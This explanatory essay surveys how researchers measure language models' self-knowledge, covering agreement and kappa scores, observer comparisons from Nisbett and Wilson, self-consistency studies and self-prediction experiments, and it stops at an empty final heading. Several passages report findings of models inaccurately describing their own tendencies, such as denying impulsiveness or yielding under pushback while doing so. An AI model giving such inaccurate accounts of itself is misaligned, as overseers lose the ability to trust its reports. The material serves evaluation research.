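# Self-Knowledge and Self-Consistency in the Evaluation of Language Models

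## Why a model's statement about itself can match what it does

A language model has self-knowledge when it has correct information about itself and its reports depend on what is true of that model in particular. Researchers usually look for self-knowledge by comparing what a model says about its own behaviour with how it then behaves. They are interested partly because developers can test only a small share of the situations a deployed model will meet, and long tasks involving tools or several people are expensive to stage, so it would be convenient to simply ask the model. But a statement and a behaviour can agree for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, and a score that only counts agreements does not distinguish between those reasons.

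### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next, using billions of numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. During fine-tuning, they adjust the weights again on a smaller set of examples or graded answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

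To write a reply, the software picks one token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking the token is called sampling, and it depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the same model, given the same question, can keep an answer in one run and abandon it in the next. Researchers therefore have to measure a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations) as a rate over many trials.

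The context window is the text that the model can read at one time, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context and can affect what the model writes next. A new conversation starts without the text of the previous one, and since the previous conversation did not change the weights, the model has no trace of it. Some products save notes and paste them into later conversations, but this "memory" is also just text in the context.

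A model in a fresh conversation cannot recall its past behaviour as a person can, so anything it has to go on about its own tendencies must come from its weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a study of how well twelve models predict their own behaviour, suggests that tendencies are especially hard for a model to know in this way. A model works out its reply to a single prompt while processing that prompt, but no single run of the computation represents how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of prompts. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as an interpretation of their results and did not measure it directly.

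### The pushback test

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would abandon a correct answer if the user insisted that the answer was wrong. The model replies, "I would keep my answer." The evaluator then tests whether it does.

Blandfort and Pawar ran a version of this. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, then insisted in a second message that a different option was correct. For each subject, they used 20 questions and calculated the share of initially correct answers that the model gave up. Separately, they asked the model how many times out of 100 it would give in to such a message.

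If the model's statement "I would keep my answer" proves true, the reason may be that the model tracks its own disposition. In that case the statement depends on the behaviour, so if training had produced a model that abandons its answer half the time, that model would have replied differently to the same question. Self-knowledge requires this dependence, which a correct reply alone does not establish.

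A model can also answer a question about itself from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which is plentiful in pretraining text. The answer will then be right if the model is typical and wrong if it is unusual. Blandfort and Pawar favour this explanation for most of the self-descriptions they collected. They argue that pretraining supplies this knowledge and that nothing in pretraining or in later training on human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The same general knowledge can also be wrong about many models at once. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models and found that every one rated itself in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, while most behaved impulsively in the test scenarios.

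A model's statement can also match its behaviour because of in-context influence, the effect of an earlier statement that is still in the text the model reads. If a model says it will stand firm under pushback and the pushback comes in the same conversation, standing firm is a natural way to continue the text, so the statement helps to bring about the behaviour. Even a statement chosen by coin toss could come true this way. Evaluators can rule this out by session separation, which means eliciting the statement and the behaviour in independent conversations.

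A model's statement about itself may also match what it does only because the behaviour is common. Suppose a model keeps its answer in 95 of 100 cases and always predicts that it will. Its predictions are right 95% of the time, but they don't help identify the five cases in which it changes its answer. If another model made the same prediction every time but kept its answer in only 60 of the 100 cases, agreement would be 60%, because agreement here equals the rate at which the model keeps its answer.

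The constant answer can be compared with two other ways of forecasting the same 100 cases. One forecaster knows that there will be five failures but picks the five cases at random. Another has some insight, flags five cases and gets three right.

| Forecast | Failures caught (of 5) | False alarms | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I will keep my answer" | 0 | 0 | 95% | undefined |
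| Five cases flagged at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average | 90.5% on average | 0 on average |
| Five cases flagged with some insight | 3 | 2 | 96% | 0.58 |

Measured by agreement, the forecaster with insight beats the constant answer by only one point, and the forecaster who at least knows the failure rate comes last. Correlation separates them much better. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the forecast rises with the behaviour. For the constant answer it is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the forecasts, which is zero. Llama-3.3-70B gave such a constant answer in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, where it estimated its own rate of giving in at 0% for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar score such answers as zero.

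A constant answer can still be roughly right about the overall rate. For the model that holds firm 95 times in 100, "I give in about 5 times in 100" would be a true and useful answer, even though it would not identify any of the individual failures. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report the size and direction of the error in the predicted rates alongside the correlation. But a model could also get the overall rate right from generic knowledge, if most assistants give in about that often.

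Separating sessions controls for in-context influence, and a suitable score controls for the base rate. Even with both, an evaluator can't distinguish a model that knows itself from one that knows about AI assistants. To do that, the evaluator needs to find out how well someone else would have done on the same question. Psychologists were already making this comparison with people in the 1970s.

### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

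Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people explain why they chose or judged as they did, they mostly rely on a theory about what plausibly causes such a response, usually one they share with everybody around them. To them, it feels as though they are looking inward and observing the cause. On this account, their explanation is right when the theory happens to fit the case.

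The best-known evidence is a set of anecdotes about people misidentifying the reasons for their own behaviour. In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs intended to prompt particular answers to later questions. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make them answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

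These stories establish less than people often take from them. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that a subject who named some other cause may have been right that it mattered more. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to err. Even striking errors are compatible with people having real but unreliable insight into their own minds.

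Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked them to judge which cues would affect which answers. These observers' judgments correlated positively with the subjects' reports about themselves, and both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. Earlier research had found a similar pattern among bystanders, who are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present. Subjects denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also denied that the presence of others would make any difference. The observers could not look inside the subjects' minds, yet they gave similar answers and made similar mistakes. The simplest explanation is that both groups drew on the same theories.

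Nisbett and Nancy Bellows measured this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report in detail. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then reported how each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, were given questions of the form "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive" and said how that would affect their judgment.

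The readers' and observers' reports correlated with each other at .89 for liking, .84 for sympathy, .99 for intelligence and .77 for flexibility. But the readers' reports correlated with the factors' real effects at −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility, and the observers did about equally badly. The readers did well only on intelligence, with a correlation of .94, compared with .98 for the observers.

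On liking, sympathy and flexibility, then, the groups tied because neither knew the answer. The intelligence result matters more for evaluating language models, because people with no access to the subjects' minds could reproduce nearly perfect self-reports from a one-line description. They could do so because the culture is fairly clear about what counts as a sign of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can manage from a general description of the situation. An observer comparison holds a self-report to that standard, whether the observer is a person or another model.

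The experiment has weaknesses. Each correlation covers only five factors, and the comparison uses group averages, which hide whatever an individual may have known about her own unusual reactions. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, objected that similarity between subjects and observers confounds the comparison between them. This last objection seems right but limited. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, one by introspection and the other by reasoning, so a match between subjects and observers does not prove that the subjects had no access to their own cognitive processes. It does mean that the subjects' accuracy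 is no evidence of access, which is the more useful lesson for evaluation.

People sometimes describe how they chose more accurately than observers who saw the same choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with each option varying on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They were told at the outset to pay attention to how they chose. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The average correlation was .80 in the first study of homes and .57 for films. Observers, who were offered a cash bonus for accuracy, then saw all of a participant's choices and estimated the weights. Their correlations were lower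 by .17 for homes and .25 for films.

These observers had far more information than the ones in 1977, but the people who had made the choices still did better, which suggests they knew something the observers didn't. That knowledge need not come from introspection, since people may hold private theories about themselves ("I will always give up space for a good location"). Morris and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that observers who resembled a participant demographically did no better. This counts against private theories that follow age or background but does not rule out others. Philosophers disagree about whether self-knowledge requires any advantage over outsiders.

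Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a simpler control. To find out whether stockbrokers know how they weigh the facts about a share, a researcher can ask them how the average stockbroker weighs those facts, then check whether the answers predict their own decisions just as well as their answers about themselves do. Blandfort and Pawar apply this control to language models by asking each question twice, once about "you" and once about a capable AI assistant. In the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% to both.

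### The capacities to separate

Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were explaining judgments they had already made, while the pushback question asks for a forecast. A model might be good at one and bad at the other, and there are further things that "the model knows itself" could mean:

- Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own outputs, so a model that denies giving in every time it is asked is consistent even if the denial is false.
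- Self-prediction is forecasting one's own output, such as the reply to this particular user disputing this particular answer.
- Knowing one's dispositions is being right about one's own rates of behaviour, such as how often one gives in across many such disputes.
- Calibration is a match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, so that answers given with 80% confidence turn out correct about 80% of the time.
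- Acting in line with stated reasons means that the considerations a model cites, such as "the user offered no new evidence", are the ones that determine whether it keeps its answer.

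## Self-consistency: agreement among a model's own outputs

Self-consistency is the easiest of these capacities to measure because an evaluator needs only the model's outputs, not correct answers. But researchers use the term for several kinds of agreement, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of agreement | What the evaluator compares | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Answers to the same question in separate runs | Agreement rate, Cohen's kappa |
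| Across related questions | Answers that logically constrain each other | Share of answers that would have to change to remove all contradictions |
| With earlier answers | Answers to one question after different earlier answers in the conversation | Shift in the log-odds of the later answer |
| Between words and deeds | Stated values or preferences, and behaviour | Correlation, or how often behaviour follows the stated preference |

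### Repeated runs

In machine learning, "self-consistency" often means a technique for getting better answers, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The technique works because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common answer can be right even when the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

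The share of samples that agree also shows how consistent the model is, and some researchers use it as a confidence score. For a set of items, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which all runs give the same answer. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models classified the structure of arguments in three runs each, and their agreement rates were between 81% and 89%. Models that grade other models' answers can be much less stable. On one of the benchmarks in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable grader, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

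The agreement rate is misleading when one answer dominates. Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 100 yes/no questions twice. Model A says "yes" to five questions in each run, but to five different ones the second time. Model B says "yes" to 50 questions in each run, and 45 of them are the same. Both models have an agreement rate of 90%, even though Model A never repeats a "yes".

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Answers differ | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
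|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Model B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the two runs would reach if each kept its mix of answers but assigned them to questions at random. For Model A, that is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90, so kappa is just below zero. Knowing that Model A answered "yes" in one run therefore doesn't help predict its answer in the other. Model B's kappa of 0.80 reflects real stability. For three or more runs, researchers use related statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha.

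Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two annotator models agreed on 97% of their yes/no codes, but kappa was only 0.60 because about 5% of responses fell into the rarer category. If a model gives the same answer to everything, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. It is best to report the agreement rate, kappa and the frequency of each answer together.

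### Consistent and wrong, variable and right

A model that gives in to pushback half the time but denies doing so in each of 100 new conversations would have an agreement rate of 100%, even though all its reports would be false.

A model might pick option A over option B 60% of the time and accurately report that rate when asked in a separate conversation. Two of its choices would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is close to chance. The report still counts as self-knowledge if it would have been different had training produced a different rate. Making the model more consistent could even make the report false. For example, a majority vote over 41 samples would return A about 90% of the time, not the reported 60%.

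Consistent errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models answered wrongly at temperature 0, then drew 15 more answers to each at a higher temperature. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking the same model again cannot expose these errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them for being stable, but asking a different model often can. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

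Letting the model reason longer does not reliably help either. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after a full chain of thought and found that the reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer.

### Related questions

A model can also repeat each answer perfectly and still contradict itself across questions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models to compare every pair in sets of objects, such as 20 historical figures or 20 US cities, by date or location.

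To score the dates, Lin and colleagues drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier object to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the objects fit on a single line with every arrow pointing forward. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, the arrows form a loop and at least one must point backward. The inconsistency score is the smallest possible number of backward arrows divided by the number of pairs. Finding that minimum is computationally very hard, so they approximated it, and their score can overstate the true inconsistency. A second method, which moved the objects along a line to reduce conflicts with the model's answers, gave very similar scores (a correlation of .98).

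No model was fully consistent. On older historical figures, such as the Norman writer Wace, the inconsistency rate was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 83.7% for a small DeepSeek model. On recent figures such as Steve Jobs, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o never contradicted itself on US cities. The models were probably more coherent where they knew more. In a separate family-tree task, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

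Lin and colleagues point out that a model could have a perfectly coherent picture of the world in which every country lies at the North Pole. Their score would not detect such an error. A model that reversed the order of all dates would still get a perfect 0%, because its answers would fit a single consistent order.

Coherence is a more useful test where people disagree about the right answer. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave models near-identical moral scenarios under the same ethical stance and found that their judgments were inconsistent. An evaluator can object to this inconsistency without deciding which judgment was correct.

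### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Models also tend to stay consistent with their earlier outputs. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible in the context. But a model would usually give the same answer again without seeing the first one, so it is hard to tell how much of the later agreement comes from the earlier text.

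Armstrong (2026) solved this problem in *Written Once, Read Differently* by choosing the first answer for the model. The experiment covered 22 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, and it went as follows:

1. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four domains (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and applied them to 120 entities. For chess, they included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Asking every pair of questions in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs.
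2. The instructions told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. The first question followed, and then Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn, whatever the model would have said.
3. The conversation continued with the second question. Armstrong read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and calculated the log-odds, the logarithm of the first divided by the second.
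4. The difference between the log-odds after a planted "Yes" and after a planted "No" is the coupling. If the probability of "Yes" is 80% in one case and 60% in the other, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is 0.98.

The two conversations differ in a single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. On average, changing it moved the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

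The second answer often shifted away from the planted one. In 15 of the 19 models with assistant-style fine-tuning, a planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for fewer than half of the pairs. This can be coherent, since somebody who calls a tomato a fruit should be less willing to call it a vegetable. But coherence can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which changed with the instructions even though the questions were the same. A planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12% of its pairs when it answered as a survey respondent and for 81% when the instructions called it a helpful assistant.

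Armstrong then looked for the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activations at a planted "No" from those at a planted "Yes", which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with correlations between .43 and .85 depending on the model. These correlations come from entities that Armstrong had not used to choose which layer to examine.

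Averaging over the questions gave one shared direction for each model. To test whether this direction matters, Armstrong removed it by replacing each activation's component along it with a typical value, across a band of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% in the fine-tuned models.

This is good evidence that the shared direction carries the effect, but it is less clear that the direction represents a commitment to an earlier answer. Removing it also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Even when the removal skipped the first token of the text, Qwen3-4B changed its yes-or-no answer on about a third of these questions. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. The experiment also covers only one-word answers that the model did not choose itself.

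The planted answers had nothing to do with the model's views but still changed its next outputs. Using separate sessions rules out this in-context influence.

### Words and deeds

People also call a model self-consistent if it acts on the values it professes. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) measures this partly by how often a model's chosen action matches its stated value, and finds poor alignment in six models. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then had them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit. The questionnaire scores and the values expressed in the choices correlated at only .32 on average, compared with .41 for 47 people who did the same tasks.

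The models' choices correlated with each other at .99 or higher. An evaluator trying to predict which values a model would favour in the dilemmas would have done far better using another model's choices than the model's own questionnaire answers.

Preferences can be highly consistent in one setting and have no visible effect in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals or enacting different policies. For each model, they fitted a number, called a utility, to every outcome, so that the model was more likely to choose the outcome with the higher utility. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

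If these preferences motivate the models, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

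The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs. dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% |
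| "World-class" writer or translator vs. "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause vs. no cause | 40.5% |

So the judges could detect better work, and the models could produce it. The result for harmful causes also shows that models don't simply ignore what the prize is for. Zhou and Ackerman checked other explanations and found that larger gaps in utility did not lead to larger gaps in quality, and that letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. Nor were the models already doing their best. The appeal for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, but entries for preferred outcomes were no better than those written with the ordinary prompt.

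I take this as strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals that the model pursues everywhere, but as weaker evidence about other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals. They also did not test the most capable models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found mismatches when it used elicited preferences to predict the final rounds of games, most consistently in the payoff the model earned for itself. Researchers who claim that a model's behaviour agrees with what it says should therefore specify which behaviour they mean.

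### The value of consistency and its limits

Consistency is useful even if it reveals nothing about self-knowledge. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variability as a hazard in itself. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to work around than one that fails equally often at random. Users have reason to distrust an agent that approves a request on one run and denies it on the next. If an agent takes different steps each time, its work is also harder to audit.

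Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, find the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)², which they average over tasks. An agent scores 0 if it succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. They therefore report accuracy separately, along with whether the agent's confidence predicts its success. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose considerably more. They also note that some variety is desirable in creative work.

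The consistency of a model's self-reports puts an upper limit on their accuracy, but no lower limit. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about fixed facts about itself in two runs, and its answers differ on 30% of the questions. One answer in each differing pair must be false, so at most 85% of all the answers can be true. If the two runs agree on every question, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers could be true. Even if all of them are true, the model might have drawn them from generic knowledge about AI assistants.

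## Self-prediction: foreseeing a single output

In self-prediction, the evaluator scores the model's forecast against what the model does in a separate run, so the forecast can be wrong. In a test of self-consistency, by contrast, neither of two conflicting outputs counts as the correct one.

### How the task works

The evaluator describes a hypothetical prompt and asks the model to predict one property of its reply. For example, the evaluator might ask what the second character of the model's reply to "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?" would be. The evaluator then gives the model the prompt by itself in a new conversation, usually at temperature 0. If the model replies "China", the correct prediction was "h".

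Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used questions such as these:

| Hypothetical prompt | Question about the reply |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the" | What is its second character? |
| Continue the number sequence 1, 4, 6 | Is it even or odd? |
| Answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU | Is it either B or D? |
| Decide whether a company should raise its prices | Is it the more wealth-seeking option? |

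They asked for a property of the reply because asking for the whole reply would make the task trivial. The model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the prompt, and its forecast would match its behaviour because it had answered the same question twice. Predicting the second character takes a further step, since "h" is not a sensible answer to a question about countries.

The evaluator also has to stop the model from writing out a chain of thought before it answers. Otherwise the model could write "China" and then report its second letter, which takes no foresight. Binder and colleagues justify the rule differently, saying that they expected basic introspective abilities not to depend on written reasoning and left such reasoning for later work.

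Forecasts like these have little practical value, because anyone who wants to know the reply can run the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation, and let them query themselves through an API to find out. But because the actual reply is so easy to get, researchers can score many thousands of forecasts, which makes the task useful for testing whether a model knows anything about itself.

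### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues tested four older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Before any special training, these models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own replies, paired with the correct answers. These questions came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences and sequences of countries. The test asked about the same properties but used six other datasets, including sequences of animals.

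On these new datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may have come from fewer refusals. Models without the training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes with the explanation that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as an error.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing two models that have both had the training:

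1. Fine-tune Llama to predict its own replies.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, with Llama's replies as the truth.
3. Ask both models about Llama's replies to prompts from the new datasets.

Llama predicted its own outputs with 48.5% accuracy, 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted them (31.8%), even though GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. GPT-4o also predicted its own outputs better than Llama predicted them (49.4% versus 36.6%). A difference in general ability could explain one of these results but not both. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

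When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so its errors were not simply due to a lack of examples.

The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how often they gave their less common replies. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second character of its reply 70% of the time. On one such task, training Llama on its own replies reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while the model trained on another model's behaviour only reached 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only each model's top answer.

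After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's replies had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the forecasts depended on the model's own behaviour, as self-knowledge requires. The ability is fragile, since models lost it after larger amounts of the new training.

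The ability did not extend far beyond short replies. Most models could not beat always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether their film review would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a reply would be. The training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.47 to 0.48, and the only clear improvement was in a task that closely resembled the training.

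### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation, which means internally computing the reply they would give, and then the property of that reply, before writing anything. If the hypothetical prompt is to complete "Near the summits of Mount", one layer might compute "Fuji" and a later layer its second letter, "u".

Self-simulation would explain why forecasts followed the changed behaviour, because new weights would also produce a new simulated reply. It would also explain the failures on long replies, since a model can perhaps compute one word internally but not a whole film review. However, Binder and colleagues inferred self-simulation from behaviour and did not look for it inside the models.

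Self-simulation requires less self-awareness than the name may suggest. A model can answer "What is the second letter of the capital of France?" by computing "Paris" and then "a", without representing anything about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders but does not require it to represent its own computation. Some definitions of introspection require such a representation.

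### A model resembles itself most

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model's advantage in predicting itself may only reflect similarity. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its way of making predictions is likely to fit its own behaviour best. To show that it has special access to itself, a model would need to predict its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model could predict that same behaviour.

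A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the forecasts concern a yes/no property of the reply. Model A has a twin with the same design and training data, which gives the same answer as A on 95% of prompts. An unrelated model B gives the same answer on 70%. When asked about A, each model works out what it would say itself, gets this right 80% of the time and reports the result. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether it agrees with A, the scores are as follows:

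| Predictor | Same answer as A | Accuracy in predicting A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% |
| Twin | 95% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% |
| B | 70% | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62% |

The second product in each sum covers the cases where a model is wrong about itself and also differs from A, so the two mismatches cancel out. A beats B by 18 points, about as much as Llama beat GPT-4o, but beats its twin by only three. The example leaves out that GPT-4o had also trained on Llama's replies. But that training could only teach GPT-4o patterns that appeared in the training examples, while Llama could still draw on everything that determines its own replies.

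Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, for an advantage beyond similarity. They did not train the models in self-prediction. In the first task, the models compared pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". In the second, they chose between two words to continue a text. The text came from Wikipedia or recent news, or was grammatical nonsense or a random string of words. The last two kinds have no correct continuation, so models had more room to differ.

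Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences or words. For the prompted measure, they asked the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. For every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, they then calculated how well one model's prompted preferences correlated with the other's direct preferences.

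They fitted these correlations with a regression:

correlation = constant + b × similarity + an adjustment for the type of pair

Similarity here is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The adjustment is zero when a model is paired with itself, so if models had special access to themselves, the adjustments for all other pairs should be negative. For the grammar task, the regression gave these results:

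| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.103 |
| Same model with a different random seed | 0.004 |
| Version before or after assistant training | 0.020 |
| Another model in the same family | 0.052 |
| Unrelated model | 0.050 |

More similar models predicted each other better, and none of the adjustments was negative. The first two were not significantly different from zero, and the last two were significantly positive. The word task gave the same pattern on all four kinds of text. Song and colleagues also separately examined versions of the OLMo models trained on the same data in a different order. A model's prompted answers were no more closely related to its own probabilities than to those of the other versions.

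The positive adjustments do not show that unrelated models have special insight, because the regression assumes a straight-line relationship with similarity and the adjustments can absorb any curve in the actual relationship. The comparison with near-twins is cleaner because it hardly depends on that assumption.

But this regression would not detect self-simulation either. In the example above, accuracy is exactly 20% plus 60% times similarity for all three predictors, so the adjustment for "self" would be zero even though A works out its own reply correctly 80% of the time. The null result is evidence that the models lack an additional source of information that is only about themselves. The low correlations are better evidence that these models were not simulating themselves. In the grammar task, even a model's own prompted and direct preferences never correlated above .25.

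Song and colleagues' findings are also limited evidence about Binder and colleagues' models. Only three of the eight question wordings in the grammar task asked what the model itself would produce. The other five asked about English, and a model could answer those well without using its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues' models had also shown little ability to predict themselves before they were trained to do so. Song and colleagues acknowledge that another setting, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result.

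The two sets of findings are compatible. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them as showing that models predict themselves better than others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of how they process information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found both patterns. Models explained their own internal computations better than other models could, but they also explained other models better the more similar those models were. To test whether self-prediction depends on such access or on similarity, researchers could train a nearly identical model on the first model's replies and test both on prompts where they behave differently.

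### Introspect-Bench

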